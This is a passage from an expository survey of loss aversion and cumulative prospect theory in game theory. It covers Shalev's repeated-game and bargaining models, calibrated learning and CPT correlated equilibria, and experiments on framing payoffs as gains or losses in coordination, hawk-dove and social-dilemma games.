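With three rounds and α close to 0, a new kind of path becomes possible, in which the players mix in the first round, repeat the same actions in the second and mix again in the third. The winner repeats his action because a loss would be a drop from his first-round payoff. The loser accepts a second loss, even though he could win by switching, because after a win he would risk a drop in the final round.

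The battle of the sexes shows something similar in a game where both players want to coordinate. The row player prefers to meet at A and the column player at B:

| | Column player goes to A | Column player goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player goes to A** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row player goes to B** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

With two rounds and α near 0, Shalev finds four equilibrium paths without randomization. In two of them the players meet at the same place both times. In the other two they deliberately miss each other in the first round, each going to the place the other prefers, and then meet in the second. Suppose they plan to meet at A in the second round. If the column player goes to B in the first round instead, she meets the row player there and earns 2. They then meet at A, where she earns 1, a fall of 1. Her total is 3 − c, against 1 if she keeps to the plan, so she is deterred if c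 is at least 2. If the row player deviates by going to A in the first round, they meet at B in the second, and a c of 1 is enough to deter the deviation. Shalev notes that if rises count as well and α is near 0, meeting at A in the first round can't be part of an equilibrium of the two-round game, because players want to start as low as possible.

Even in the final round, play need not be an equilibrium of the stage game. Suppose the players have just met at A, so the column player's reference point is 1. In the final round's mixed equilibrium, the row player chooses A with probability (2 + c)/(3 + 2c). This is 2/3 without loss aversion and 0.59 at c = 1.25, and it approaches 1/2 as c grows. At 0.59 the column player is indifferent between her two actions, although A earns her 0.59 on average and B earns her 0.82. B gives her a chance of 2 but also a 59 percent chance of dropping to 0, compared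 with 41 percent if she chooses A.

### The infinite game in which only falls matter

For infinitely repeated games, Shalev analyzes the case α = 0, where a player cares only about her average fall in payoff per round. He does not claim this is realistic, but uses it as the opposite extreme from the standard model. Because payoffs are bounded, the average rise equals the average fall in the long run, and each is half the average absolute change, so ignoring gains loses no information.

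A player who earns the same payoff in every round has no falls, and no stream of payoffs can be better than one without falls. Any pair of actions repeated forever is therefore an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, one player can cooperate forever while the other defects forever. The cooperator earns 0 in every round, but she has no reason to stop because her payoff never falls. Under the ordinary folk theorem this could not be an equilibrium, because she can guarantee herself 1 by defecting.

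In Shalev's version of the folk theorem, as in the ordinary one, the equilibrium payoffs are those that are both feasible and individually rational, but both terms change their meaning. Feasibility depends on cycles of outcomes. Two players who alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, for example, each suffer a fall of 3 in every second round, an average of 1.5 per round. Since the stage game has finitely many outcomes, any long stream keeps repeating outcomes, so one can cut it into cycles, with a remainder too short to affect the average. The feasible values are therefore the weighted averages of the losses in such cycles, multiplied by each player's λ.

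Individual rationality depends on how large an average fall the other players can force on someone. A punisher wants to make her payoffs unsteady, and low payoffs alone do no harm. If her payoff is 1 when two coins match and 0 when they differ, the punisher does best to toss his coin, which gives her an average fall of 1/4. If he decides alone whether she gets 1 or 0, he should alternate, for an average fall of 1/2. Other games call for a mixture of the two methods. Here are her payoffs in one of them, where the punisher chooses the column:

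| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 6 | 4 |

If he always mixes Left and Middle evenly, she earns 6 or 0 with equal chances, and her average fall per round is 1.5. He can increase this by choosing Right whenever she has just earned 0 and mixing Left and Middle evenly otherwise. Her payoff can't fall below 0, so he raises it to 4 in the next round. Under this strategy, she earns 0, 4 and 6 equally often, and her average fall per round is 5/3.

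Shalev proves that every game has an optimal punishment that is stationary, meaning that the punishers' actions depend only on what happened in the previous round. He treats the previous round's outcome as the state of a stochastic game, in which payoffs depend on a state that the players' actions change. Here the next state is the players' current actions, and Eilon Solan had proved that stationary optimal strategies exist for games of that type.

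Finding the punishment is harder than proving that it exists. A greedy strategy, in which the punisher makes her next change in payoff as large as possible in every round, can fail. Shalev shows this by contradiction, using the battle of the sexes with the column player as the punisher.

1. The greedy punisher goes to A with probability 1/3 if she has just earned 0 or 2, and for certain if she has just earned 1. Whatever she then does, her expected change is 2/3 after a 0, 1 after a 1 and 4/3 after a 2.
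2. She can't influence the next change, but she can influence which payoff she moves to. Her best reply is to go to B after a 0 or a 1, which keeps her away from 2. She then earns 0 in three rounds out of five and 1 in the other two, for an average fall of 0.4.
3. If the greedy strategy were optimal, 0.4 would be the most that any punisher could inflict on a player who defends herself as well as possible. Her best defense would also have to be a best reply to the greedy strategy, so it would have to send her to B after a 0 or a 1.
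4. Against that defense, however, the punisher can go to B after a 0 and to A after a 1. Her payoffs then alternate between 0 and 1, and her average fall is 0.5. The greedy strategy is therefore not optimal.

Shalev's printed proof mistakenly has her going to A after a 0, but the argument works with the reply given here. Greedy punishment is close to optimal in this game. Solving the stochastic game numerically gives an optimal punishment with an average fall of about 0.41. In it, he goes to A with probability 0.31 after a 0, always after a 1, and with probability 0.38 after a 2.

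Shalev leaves open how to construct an optimal punishment in general. He notes that ignoring gains is harmless in the infinite game but matters when the number of rounds is finite, as the first-round effects above show. He also notes that his results for infinite games assume extreme loss aversion. He states that similar propositions hold when payoffs count too, but that the trade-off between payoffs and changes makes the analysis much more complicated. That trade-off matters in practice. At the median estimate of loss aversion, the prisoner's dilemma result still holds, but the results in which a player loses first at matching pennies or the players miss each other in the battle of the sexes do not.

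### Bargaining with alternating offers

Loss aversion can help both players in the prisoner's dilemma by making the drop in payoff after a defection hurt more, but in bargaining a player's loss aversion mostly helps his opponent. In Ariel Rubinstein's standard bargaining model, two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie until one accepts the other's offer. Each round of delay shrinks the pie to a fraction δ of its size. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the first offer gives the other player exactly what he could get by waiting, and he accepts it at once. The proposer's share is 1/(1 + δ), which approaches one half as δ approaches 1.

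*Loss Aversion and Bargaining* (Shalev, 1997; journal version 2002) adds a moving reference point to this model. A player who waits a round compares what a division is worth now with what it was worth the round before, and counts the drop as a loss. Her discount factor falls from δ to δ − λ(1 − δ), so loss aversion works as extra impatience. With δ = 0.9 and λ = 1.25, it falls to 0.775. If she makes the first offer to a partner who is not loss averse, her share is 33 percent instead of 53.

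As δ approaches 1, the first proposer's share approaches

(1 + λ₂)/(2 + λ₁ + λ₂),

where λ₁ is her own loss aversion and λ₂ her partner's. Two equally loss-averse players split the pie evenly, but a player with λ₁ = 1.25 facing one with λ₂ = 0 gets only 31 percent. The disadvantage does not vanish when delay is cheap, because each player's cost of waiting shrinks in the same proportion.

Shalev reaches the same division with a different model, in which the two players bargain again in every period. Each player's reference point is her share in the previous period, shifted slightly by her opponent, whose influence on her expectations shrinks as they get to know each other. If neither player uses a dominated strategy, the outcomes converge to that division, whatever reference points the players started with.

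Shalev's version of alternating offers leaves out the most natural source of regret, an offer that a player turned down and can no longer get. He considered using the highest rejected offer as the reference point but decided against it because the game would then differ after every history and be very hard to solve. Driesen, Perea ý Monsuwé and Peters (2012), in *Alternating offers bargaining with loss aversion*, solved that game by constructing a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which strategies depend on past offers only through the current reference points. Loss aversion is again a disadvantage, since a player's bargaining power falls with her own loss aversion and rises with her opponent's. Feng and Tan (2019), in *Subgame Perfect Equilibrium in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game with Loss Aversion*, extended the model to players whose reference points are already above zero when bargaining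 starts.

Other rules for moving the reference point can prevent the quick agreement found in these models. In *Repeated bargaining with reference dependent preferences* (Hyndman 2011), players prefer no deal to one that gives them less than their reference points. If reference points stay fixed after a rejection, the players always agree, although the reference points affect who gets what. If reference points fall after a rejection, disagreement can occur in equilibrium, and a player may try to manipulate her opponent's reference point. *Bargaining with reference dependent preferences* shows that reference points shaped by earlier offers can lead to gradual concessions and delay, and that this inefficiency may persist even when players lose almost nothing by waiting.

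Loss aversion can also help a player whose reference point is fixed and high. In *Reference points in sequential bargaining*, Brekke, Ciccone and colleagues set each player's reference point at the share of the pie that she contributed. An offer far below it is a loss that she can reduce by rejecting it and making a counteroffer, so she can credibly hold out for more. With δ = 0.9 and a loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 for both players, a first proposer who contributed three quarters of the pie gets 72 percent, compared with 53 percent without loss aversion.

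Brekke and colleagues tested the idea with 264 students in Oslo, some of whom bargained over a pie to which each had contributed 20 or 60 units. Responders who had contributed 20 to the proposer's 60 received 34 percent of the pie if the contributions depended on a work task and 41 percent if the experimenters had assigned them at random. The difference is in the predicted direction but only marginally significant. When the contributions were reversed, the predicted share for responders at the same parameters was about 69 percent. They received 45 percent after the work task, slightly less than under random assignment, so only proposers seem to have gained from contributing more.

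## Learning from past play

The equilibria described so far assume that players already know what to expect from one another, but players who meet repeatedly can learn this from past play. In the usual learning models, players are myopic. They use past rounds only to predict the next one, then pick the best action for that round alone. They therefore never use trigger strategies, and in the prisoner's dilemma they defect in every round, whether they follow expected utility or CPT. The two theories can lead to different outcomes in games where the best action depends on what a player expects the others to do.

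### Correlated equilibrium

Learning of this kind generally leads to a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A mediator draws a combination of actions at random from a distribution that everyone knows, and privately tells each player her own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by ignoring her instruction while the others follow theirs. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' instructions are independent.

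In Chicken, a driver who goes straight gets 3 if the other swerves and 0 if not. A driver who swerves gets 2 if the other swerves and 1 if not. Suppose a mediator chooses with equal probability among three outcomes: only the first driver goes straight, only the second does, or both swerve. A driver who hears "straight" knows that the other will swerve, so she obeys. A driver who hears "swerve" thinks the other is equally likely to go straight or swerve. Either action then gives her 1.5 on average, so she has no reason to disobey. The drivers never crash and average 2 each, compared with 1.5 in the mixed equilibrium.

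In Keskin's version for CPT players, each player compares the CPT values of her actions. With a reference point of 0 and the 1992 parameters, a driver told to swerve values swerving at 1.35 and going straight at 1.11, so she now strictly prefers to obey. The mediator can therefore have both drivers swerve up to 58 percent of the time, instead of 33 percent, before she prefers to go straight.

### What players learn under expected utility

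A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as she predicts. For example, it should rain on about 30 percent of the days for which she forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain. In a game, a player forecasts her opponent's next action. She is calibrated if the long-run frequencies of his actions, over the rounds in which she makes a given forecast, match that forecast.

Suppose the motorist from the parking game parks on twenty days. She earns 1 if she pays the fee. If she skips it, she earns 3 when the warden stays away and 0 when he comes. On ten of the days she forecasts a 50 percent chance that he will come, and he comes on five. On the other ten she forecasts 90 percent, and he comes on nine. Her forecasts are calibrated, since they match how often he comes. She skips the fee when her forecast is 50 percent, because skipping then averages 1.5, and pays when it is 90 percent.

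A player's regret for an action is how much higher her average payoff would have been if she had replaced it with another every time she played it. This motorist has no regret, because she earned 15 on the days she skipped, when paying would have earned 10, and 10 on the days she paid, when skipping would have earned 3. A motorist who forecasts 50 percent every day is not calibrated, because the warden comes on 14 of the 20 days. She always skips and earns 18, while paying every day would have earned 20, so her regret is 0.1 per day.

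Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, proved that if all players are calibrated and best respond to their forecasts, the record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. The record here is the share of rounds in which each combination of actions occurred. The proof looks at all the rounds in which a player chose some action A:

1. In each of these rounds, A was a best reply to her forecast.
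2. Because she is calibrated, the frequencies of the others' actions over these rounds approach a weighted average of her forecasts.
3. Under expected utility, an action that is best against each of several forecasts is also best against any average of them.
4. So A is a best reply to what the others actually did when she played it, and a player whom a mediator told to play A would obey.

No deterministic forecasting rule is calibrated against every possible sequence of events. However, Foster and Vohra showed that a player who randomizes her forecasts in the right way will almost certainly end up close to calibrated, whatever the other player does.

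Calibrated forecasts alone do not guarantee a correlated equilibrium, as their example from matching pennies shows. Both players forecast even odds in every round, and both show tails in odd rounds and heads in even ones. Their forecasts are calibrated and every action is a best reply to them, but the player who wants the coins to match wins every time. The theorem excludes this case by requiring each player to break ties in the same way whenever she makes the same forecast.

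Players can also learn without forecasting what others will do. Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, proposed a rule they call regret matching. After each round, a player switches to each alternative action with a probability proportional to her regret for not having played it instead, and otherwise repeats her last action. She needs to know the history of play and her own payoffs, but not the other players' payoffs. If everyone follows the rule, the empirical distribution of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria with probability one, although it may never settle on a single equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell also showed that the distribution approaches this set exactly when all regrets vanish, and that under a variant of the rule a single player's regrets vanish whatever the others do.

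### Where this fails under probability weighting

Step 3 of Foster and Vohra's proof needs the independence axiom, so it is open to question under CPT. In an example from Phade and Anantharam (2018), in *Learning in Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Preferences*, it fails. The row player can choose a safe action or a risky one, whose payoffs come from the two lotteries in Keskin's example:

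| | I | II | III | IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Risky** | 4.60, 1 | 3.30, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Safe** | 1.99, 0 | 1.99, 0 | 1.99, 0 | 1.99, 0 |

The row player has the same preferences as the player in Keskin's example. The column player maximizes expected utility.

| Row player's forecast | Value of Risky | Value of Safe |
|---|---|---|
| I or III, equally likely | 2 | 1.99 |
| II or IV, equally likely | 2 | 1.99 |
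| All four equally likely | 1.985 | 1.99 |

Suppose the column player cycles through columns I, II, III and IV in order. The row player forecasts equal chances of I and III in odd rounds, and equal chances of II and IV in even rounds. Her forecasts are calibrated, because I and III come up equally often in odd rounds, as do II and IV in even rounds. Risky is her best reply to both forecasts, so she plays it in every round.

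The record of play therefore approaches a distribution in which the row player chooses Risky and each of the four columns occurs a quarter of the time. If a mediator drew from this distribution and told her to play Risky, she would think all four columns equally likely, value Risky at 1.985 and choose Safe. The record therefore does not approach a CPT correlated equilibrium, however long they play.

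The column player in the example earns 1 against Risky in any column, so he has no reason to cycle if he always makes the same forecast and breaks ties the same way. Phade and Anantharam give him a reason by adding a third player. Two players now choose columns, and everyone gets −1 if the two choices differ. Each of the two correctly forecasts the other's next column and does best to match it.

The row player's forecasts are calibrated but rather crude, since she could predict the cycle exactly. Other calibrated forecasts lead to different records:

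| Her forecast in each round | Her play | Average payoff | Is the record a CPT correlated equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact next column | Risky against I and II, Safe against III and IV | 2.97 | Yes |
| One of two columns, as above | Always Risky | 2.22 | No |
| All four columns equally likely | Always Safe | 1.99 | Yes |

Under expected utility, all three would have to lead to a correlated equilibrium. Under cumulative prospect theory (CPT), whether they do depends on how finely the player sorts the rounds when she makes her forecasts.

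### A mediator who may send any signal

Phade and Anantharam repair the theorem by using a mediated game, in which the mediator may send each player any signal and the players decide for themselves what to do. In the example, the mediator could draw a column, tell the two players who choose columns which one it is, and tell the row player only whether it is odd or even. After either signal, she values Risky at 2 and plays it. The record from the cycle can therefore arise in a mediated game. Phade and Anantharam call a distribution that can arise this way a mediated CPT correlated equilibrium.

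Under expected utility this freedom adds no new outcomes. If Risky is best after "odd" and after "even", it is still best when the mediator replaces both signals with the instruction "play Risky". This is the revelation principle, which lets economists study only mediators who recommend actions. The principle fails for CPT players because their preferences lack betweenness. The row player takes the risk after either signal, but not after the instruction that merges them.

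The convergence theorem holds again for the larger set, the mediated CPT correlated equilibria. If all players are calibrated and choose the action with the highest CPT value, the record of play approaches this set. When a player plays an action, the frequencies she faces are still an average of forecasts to which that action is a best reply, and the mediator can reproduce this average by using a separate signal for each forecast. Phade and Anantharam also prove that, except in rare games, calibrated play can lead to any point of this set, so the theorem would not hold for a smaller one.

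In a game with two players and two actions each, the two sets are the same if the reference points are fixed. As the chance of one of the opponent's actions rises, a player's preference between her own two actions can change only once, so averaging two forecasts with the same best reply never changes that reply. Phade and Anantharam show in their paper on the geometry of equilibria that the set then has the same kind of shape as under expected utility. In Chicken it has five corners, including the 58 percent arrangement described above.

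In Ochs' game the set is a single point. With a reference point of 0 and the 1992 parameters, it is the equilibrium in beliefs in which the column player chooses Left with probability 0.12. This probability predicts behavior only if beliefs match actual play. Calibrated players' beliefs match it in the long run, so the share of rounds in which the column player chooses Left approaches 12 percent.

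### Equilibria with a gap between them

In larger games the set of CPT correlated equilibria can fall into separate pieces. Phade and Anantharam's geometry paper gives an example in which the row player weights probabilities as before and the column player maximizes expected utility. The column player earns 10 by choosing Red or Green against Top, or Yellow against Center or Bottom, and otherwise earns nothing. These are the row player's payoffs:

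| | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 69 | 61 | 20 |
| **Center** | 50 | 60 | 30 |
| **Bottom** | 101 | 41 | 0 |

Suppose the row player expects Red with probability 0.4. Her CPT values then depend on how the rest is divided between Yellow and Green:

| Chance of Yellow | Top | Center | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.81 | 37.68 | 38.78 |
| 5 percent | 39.85 | 39.96 | 39.81 |
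| 10 percent | 40.90 | 40.89 | 40.87 |

When Yellow occurs, Center gives the player its highest payoff, but Top gives only its second highest. She puts a large weight on the first few percent of a best outcome, so she comes to prefer Center as the chance of Yellow rises from 0. As the chance rises further, the weight on Yellow grows more slowly, and she prefers Top again. A mediator can therefore get her to play Top when Yellow has a chance of 0 or 10 percent, but not 5 percent. Phade and Anantharam show that no path through other equilibria connects the two sides of this gap. A mediator who may send any signal can close the gap by sending her one signal that means 0 percent and another that means 10 percent.

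The gap would be hard to detect in an experiment, because at 5 percent she prefers Center to Top by only about 0.3 percent of its value. As in expected-utility theory, the equilibria in beliefs lie on the boundary of the set of CPT correlated equilibria in every game. Phade and Anantharam leave open whether these equilibria also lie on the boundary of the larger, mediated set.

### Regret that no strategy removes

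To measure regret under CPT, a player treats her payoffs from all the rounds in which she played an action as one lottery. She compares its CPT value with that of the lottery another action would have given her in the same rounds. After the cycle of columns, the row player regrets not having played Safe, because she values her record at 1.985 and would exchange it for a sure 1.99. She regrets this even though she preferred Risky in every round and it earned her 2.22 on average.

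As under expected utility, all players' regrets vanish exactly when the record approaches the set of CPT correlated equilibria. The difference is that a CPT player may have no strategy that makes her own regrets vanish against every opponent. Phade and Anantharam prove this with the two-player version of the same game. The column player plays in blocks. For a long time he tosses a coin between I and III. He then tosses it between II and IV until he has doubled the number of rounds played. After that he returns to I and III for a block many times longer than everything before it, and so on. The row player faces this problem:

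1. At the end of a long block of I and III, these columns make up almost the whole record. Risky is the better reply to them, so she has regrets unless she played Risky nearly all the time.
2. If she goes on playing Risky while he mixes II and IV, all four columns become about equally common in the rounds in which she played it. She then regrets not having played Safe.
3. If she plays Safe in a sizable share of those rounds instead, she played it almost only against II and IV, and she regrets not having played Risky.

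Whatever she does, in every cycle there is a fixed positive probability that her regret exceeds a fixed positive amount. That amount is tiny here, because if she always plays Risky against this opponent, her long-run regret never goes much above 0.006, on a payoff of about 2. The example therefore shows that she can't guarantee vanishing regret, but it gives no reason to expect large losses. She still has a weaker guarantee that if she makes calibrated forecasts, her own part of the record will fit a mediated equilibrium, whatever the others do.

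### Games with a continuous choice

Players who choose a quantity, such as how much to buy or sell, can learn by making small adjustments toward a higher payoff. *How Irrationality Shapes Nash Equilibria* (Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić, 2025) studies households that buy electricity in advance at a fixed price. Each household later settles the difference between its purchase and its need at a random price, and all households benefit if total purchases match total need.

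In their example, two households need 7 and 4 units, and the later price is 10 with probability 0.25 and 50 with probability 0.75, or 40 on average. If the advance price is also 40, only the total matters to risk-neutral households, so any advance purchases that add up to 11 form an equilibrium. If both households have a strictly concave value function, the only equilibrium is for them to buy 7 and 4 units in advance. With any other split of the 11 units, each household bears a price risk that it can reduce by buying closer to its need.

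At other advance prices, none of the risk-neutral equilibria remain equilibria, and the new ones can be very different. Krishnan K.S. and colleagues use the value function 1 − exp(−0.1z), where z is the household's total payoff. At an advance price of 30, their formulas imply that each household buys about 0.27 units more than it needs, whereas risk-neutral households would together buy 40 units more than they need.

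Much of this distance comes from the value function they chose. A household with these preferences would value an even chance of 100 or nothing at about 7, while Tversky and Kahneman's median student valued it at $36. Because the model also has a fixed reference point and no probability weighting, the equivalence argument implies that these households are expected-utility players with a curved utility function. The comparison is therefore between risk-neutral and risk-averse players.

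The value function also affects learning. With risk-neutral households, every adjustment that benefits one household also raises a single function, called the potential, whose highest points are the equilibria, so households that take turns adjusting their purchases reach an equilibrium. When the value function applies to a household's whole payoff, the game no longer has a potential, and Krishnan K.S. and colleagues establish convergence only in some cases and only from starting points near an equilibrium.

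Krishnan K.S., Malfoy and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Global Equilibria in Non-Concave Prospect Theoretic Games*, keep the potential by applying the value function and the probability weights only to each player's private reward, and not to the benefit that all players share. The remaining difficulty is that the value function is convex for losses. The potential can then have false peaks or flat stretches, where players who follow its slope would stop too early. Their convergence result needs a condition that rules these out, the proximal Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality. Away from the limits of the players' choices it has the form

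½·‖∇Φ(x)‖² ≥ μ·(Φ* − Φ(x)),

where Φ(x) is the potential at the players' current choices x, ∇Φ(x) is its slope, Φ* is its maximum and μ is a positive constant. The farther the potential is below its maximum, the steeper it must be, so the slope can be zero only at the top.

In each step of the procedure, the players replace the potential with a simpler concave function that lies below it and touches it at their current choices, then move to the peak of that function. Under the condition, the gap between the potential and its maximum shrinks by at least a fixed proportion per step, and play converges to an equilibrium that maximizes the potential. This is closer to a joint computation than to learning from an opponent's behavior, because a coordinator carries out part of each step and all players must follow the procedure.

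In their numerical example, three sellers choose quantities, and the price is 0.5, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. All three have a target of 5 units and lose some of the common benefit if they depart from it.

| Model | Seller 1 | Seller 2 | Seller 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, risk-neutral | 11.56 | 12.09 | 13.66 |
| Probability weighting only | 12.49 | 13.09 | 14.88 |
| Value function and weighting | 5.62 | 5.65 | 5.91 |

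Probability weighting makes the sellers offer more, because the 20 percent chance of the highest price gets a weight of 36 percent. The value function more than reverses this effect and halves the quantities. Loss aversion has no effect at the equilibrium, because every seller gains even at the lowest price. The sellers offer less because their value functions level off at 1.0, 1.5 and 0.8, respectively, however large the gain. The 1992 value function has no such limit, so the halving depends on the shape that Krishnan K.S. and colleagues chose.

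## Experiments on gains and losses in repeated games

An experimenter can turn gains into losses by subtracting the same amount from every payoff of a game. Expected utility theory predicts almost no effect, since the player is at most a few dollars poorer in every outcome. For a prospect-theory player with a reference point of zero, the pure equilibria of a single play stay the same. However, the mixed equilibria, the threshold for cooperation, and the confidence she needs in another player before taking a risk that depends on him can all change.

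### Coordination games and loss avoidance

In a stag hunt, two players each choose between a safe action and a risky one. The risky action pays more than the safe one if both choose it and less if only one does. Both taking the risk is an equilibrium, and so is both playing safe. Expected utility theory does not predict which equilibrium the players will reach.

Cachon and Camerer (1996), in *Loss-Avoidance and Forward Induction in Experimental Coordination Games*, studied a game with several equilibria that all players rank in the same order. Their subjects began at poor equilibria, but coordinated on better ones when the experimenters charged a fee that made the poor ones lose money. When the fee is optional, forward induction could explain the improvement, because anyone who chooses to pay reveals that she expects to earn more than the fee. But coordination also improved when the fee was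 compulsory and paying it revealed nothing about a player's expectations. Cachon and Camerer concluded that subjects expected one another to avoid strategies that always lose money, a principle they call loss avoidance.

According to Rydval and Ortmann's summary of the results in *Loss Avoidance as Selection Principle*, loss avoidance helped players coordinate when payoffs depended on the group's median effort. It did not help when payoffs depended on the lowest effort, where a single cautious player can reduce everyone's payoff, unless forward induction favored the same outcome.

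Loss avoidance, which is easily confused with loss aversion, is a rule for guessing what other people will do, and Camerer later described it that way. Loss aversion is a property of one person's value function and applies even when she plays alone. Loss avoidance doesn't require prospect theory, because an expected-utility player who thinks others will avoid a sure loss does best to join them at the better equilibrium. Expected utility theory allows her to use the fee as a cue but doesn't predict that she will.

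Rydval and Ortmann tested the idea on 177 students in Prague. Each student played several stag hunts once each, on paper, with an unknown partner and without learning any results. The experimenters paid about 15 percent of the pairs for one randomly drawn game, on top of a fee of 100 or 200 koruna (about $3 or $7). Apart from a control game, the games' payoffs differ only by an added constant and a change of scale.

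The table shows the payoffs in koruna, the share of students who took the risk, and how likely the partner must be to take the risk before a player should do the same. The CPT column uses the full 1992 formulas with a reference point of zero.

| Game | Both take the risk | Only you do | You play safe | Chance needed, risk-neutral expected utility | Chance needed, CPT | Took the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
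| Control | 80 | 10 | 30 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 79.6% |
| Gains | 80 | 10 | 50 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 48.0% |
| Losses (gains minus 60) | 20 | −50 | −10 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 58.2% |
| Gains, tripled | 240 | 30 | 150 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 47.5% |
| Losses, tripled | 60 | −150 | −30 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 47.5% |

Subtracting 60 from every payoff raised the share of students who took the risk by about ten percentage points. At triple the stakes, the same change made no difference. The students' choices were also noisy. In the two gain games, which differ only in scale, 24 percent of students gave different answers. Between the smaller gain game and the smaller loss game, 19 percent switched to taking the risk and 9 percent switched away from it. Students at one faculty took the risk about 18 points less often in every game, a bigger gap than the change from gains to losses produced.

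Loss aversion alone does not explain the rise in risk-taking. With the 1992 value function and true probabilities, the chance of success needed to justify the risk increases slightly, from 0.60 with gains to 0.63 with losses, so fewer students should have taken it. Probability weighting reverses this prediction. In the gain game, a 79 percent chance of winning 80 gets a weight of only 0.60, which makes the sure 50 more attractive. In the loss game, the safe action is a sure loss, and a 33 percent chance of losing 50 gets a weight of 0.35, close to its true probability. CPT therefore predicts more risk-taking in the loss game even if players' expectations of each other stay the same.

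The 1992 value function does not predict the result at triple the stakes, because tripling every payoff multiplies every value by the same factor and does not change the chance needed. Rydval and Ortmann suggest that loss avoidance prevailed when the worst loss was 50 and that loss aversion outweighed it when the worst loss was 150. Their explanation requires loss aversion to grow with the stakes, but they cite an experiment by Ulrich Schmidt and Stefan Traub that found no such growth. Participants in that experiment received only a flat fee, however.

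Loss avoidance raises a player's confidence in her partner, while CPT lowers the confidence she needs, so experimenters can't distinguish the two from choice rates alone. They would also have to ask players what they expect their partners to do.

Schneider and Leland propose a rule that uses the safe payoff as the reference point. Under this rule, the player should take the risk in the control game, where the possible gain is 50 and the possible loss is 20, but not in the other small games, where the gain is 30 and the loss is 40. This fits the drop from 80 percent to about half. However, the rule doesn't explain why choices differ between the gain and loss games. Subtracting a constant moves the reference point along with the payoffs, so the rule predicts the same choices in both.

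Feltovich, Iwasaki and Oda (2010), in *Payoff levels, loss avoidance, and equilibrium selection in the Stag Hunt*, had subjects play three versions of a stag hunt whose payoffs differed only by a constant. They looked for two kinds of loss avoidance. Certain-loss avoidance means avoiding an action that is sure to lose money when another might win some, as in the Prague loss games, while possible-loss avoidance means avoiding an action that might lose money when another is sure to win some. The journal version, *Payoff Levels, Loss Avoidance, and Equilibrium Selection in Games with Multiple Equilibria*, stresses that a change in payoff levels matters when it changes the sign of a payoff.

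Subtracting 20 from the Prague gain game illustrates the second kind. The payoffs become 60, −10 and 30, so only the risky action can now lose money. The CPT player needs a chance of 0.84 to take the risk, compared with 0.79 in the original game and 0.67 after subtracting 60. So CPT, too, predicts that subtracting a constant can make players more or less willing to take the risk, depending on which payoffs it turns negative.

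Feltovich and colleagues found that the differences between versions were hard to detect in the first round and grew over time. Where the differences were significant, they went in the predicted direction. Learning can produce this pattern by leading groups that behave identically in the first round to different equilibria. Suppose that three quarters of a large group start by taking the risk, and that each player then chooses the best reply to what the group did in the previous round. A CPT player needs a share of 0.79 taking the risk to do the same in the gain game, but only 0.67 in the loss game. Everyone therefore moves to the safe action in the gain game and to the risky one in the loss game.

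### Hawk-dove games and contests

Hawk-dove is another name for Chicken, where hawk means going straight and dove means swerving. Feltovich (2011), in *The Effect of Subtracting a Constant from all Payoffs*, compared two versions whose payoffs differed only by a constant. In one, all payoffs were positive, and in the other, they were negative only when both players chose hawk. With both fixed pairs and random matching, behavior differed substantially between the versions, and the differences were statistically significant and consistent with loss aversion.

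Under prospect theory, we expect players in Chicken to choose hawk less often when a crash means a loss. If the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, subtracting half a unit from each makes only the crash a loss. Risk-neutral expected-utility players choose hawk half the time in the mixed equilibrium of either version. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 value function, a reference point of zero and no probability weighting, the equilibrium share of hawk choices falls from 44 to 31 percent.

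The effect is more convincing because it appeared under both kinds of matching. Fixed partners can settle into a pattern, such as one always giving way, or they can punish each other. Players who keep meeting strangers have much less scope for this, so their game is closer to a series of single plays. An expected-utility account of the effect would need a utility function over the experimental payoff with a kink at zero. By the equivalence argument, this is the same as loss aversion with a fixed reference point.

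Both players face the loss in Feltovich's design, so it is unclear whether each chooses dove because the crash now looks worse to her or because she is adjusting to an opponent whose values have changed, as the indifference condition requires. Wen, Masschelein and Ratan (2022), in *Loss Aversion in Asymmetric Anti-Coordination Games*, separated these explanations by exposing only the column players to a negative payoff. In the mixed equilibrium, the column players' behavior should stay the same and the row players should choose hawk less often, because a loss-averse column player would otherwise never risk hawk.

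Instead, column players chose dove more often when they faced losses, and only a few row players seemed to anticipate it. Wen and colleagues had predicted this change in column players' own choices with a level-k model, in which some players expect random play, others reply to those players, and so on for a limited number of steps. Loss aversion changed behavior, but not through the adjustment described by mixed-strategy equilibrium. The same failure to anticipate would undermine the framing test proposed earlier for the two-by-two game, because its prediction concerns the opponent of the player whose frame has changed.

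In a rent-seeking contest, players spend money to improve their chances of winning a prize, and the losers don't get their spending back. *Loss Aversion and Rent-Seeking*, an experiment from the University of Nottingham, found that more loss-averse people spent less, as the theory predicts. But people at every degree of loss aversion spent more than predicted, and the effect of loss aversion weakened as they repeated the contest.

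So repetition strengthened the effect of losses in the stag hunt and weakened it in the contest. A plausible reason is that a stag hunt has two equilibria, and a small initial difference can determine which one players learn to play. A contest usually has only one equilibrium, so the difference can fade with experience.

### Social dilemmas

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a selfish player defects in every frame under both expected utility and prospect theory. If cooperation changes with the frame, the cause must be something else, such as concern for others or mistakes. De Dreu and McCusker (1997) argued in *Gain-Loss Frames and Cooperation in Two-Person Social Dilemmas* that the effect of the frame depends on what players want.

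They started with a game that pays 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 and 0 when only one player defects. In the loss version they subtracted 4 from each payoff. Players began with no points in the gain version and 22 in the loss version. Points became lottery tickets for cash prizes. Each person made several decisions in games of this kind but never learned what the other player had done, so players couldn't reward or punish each other.

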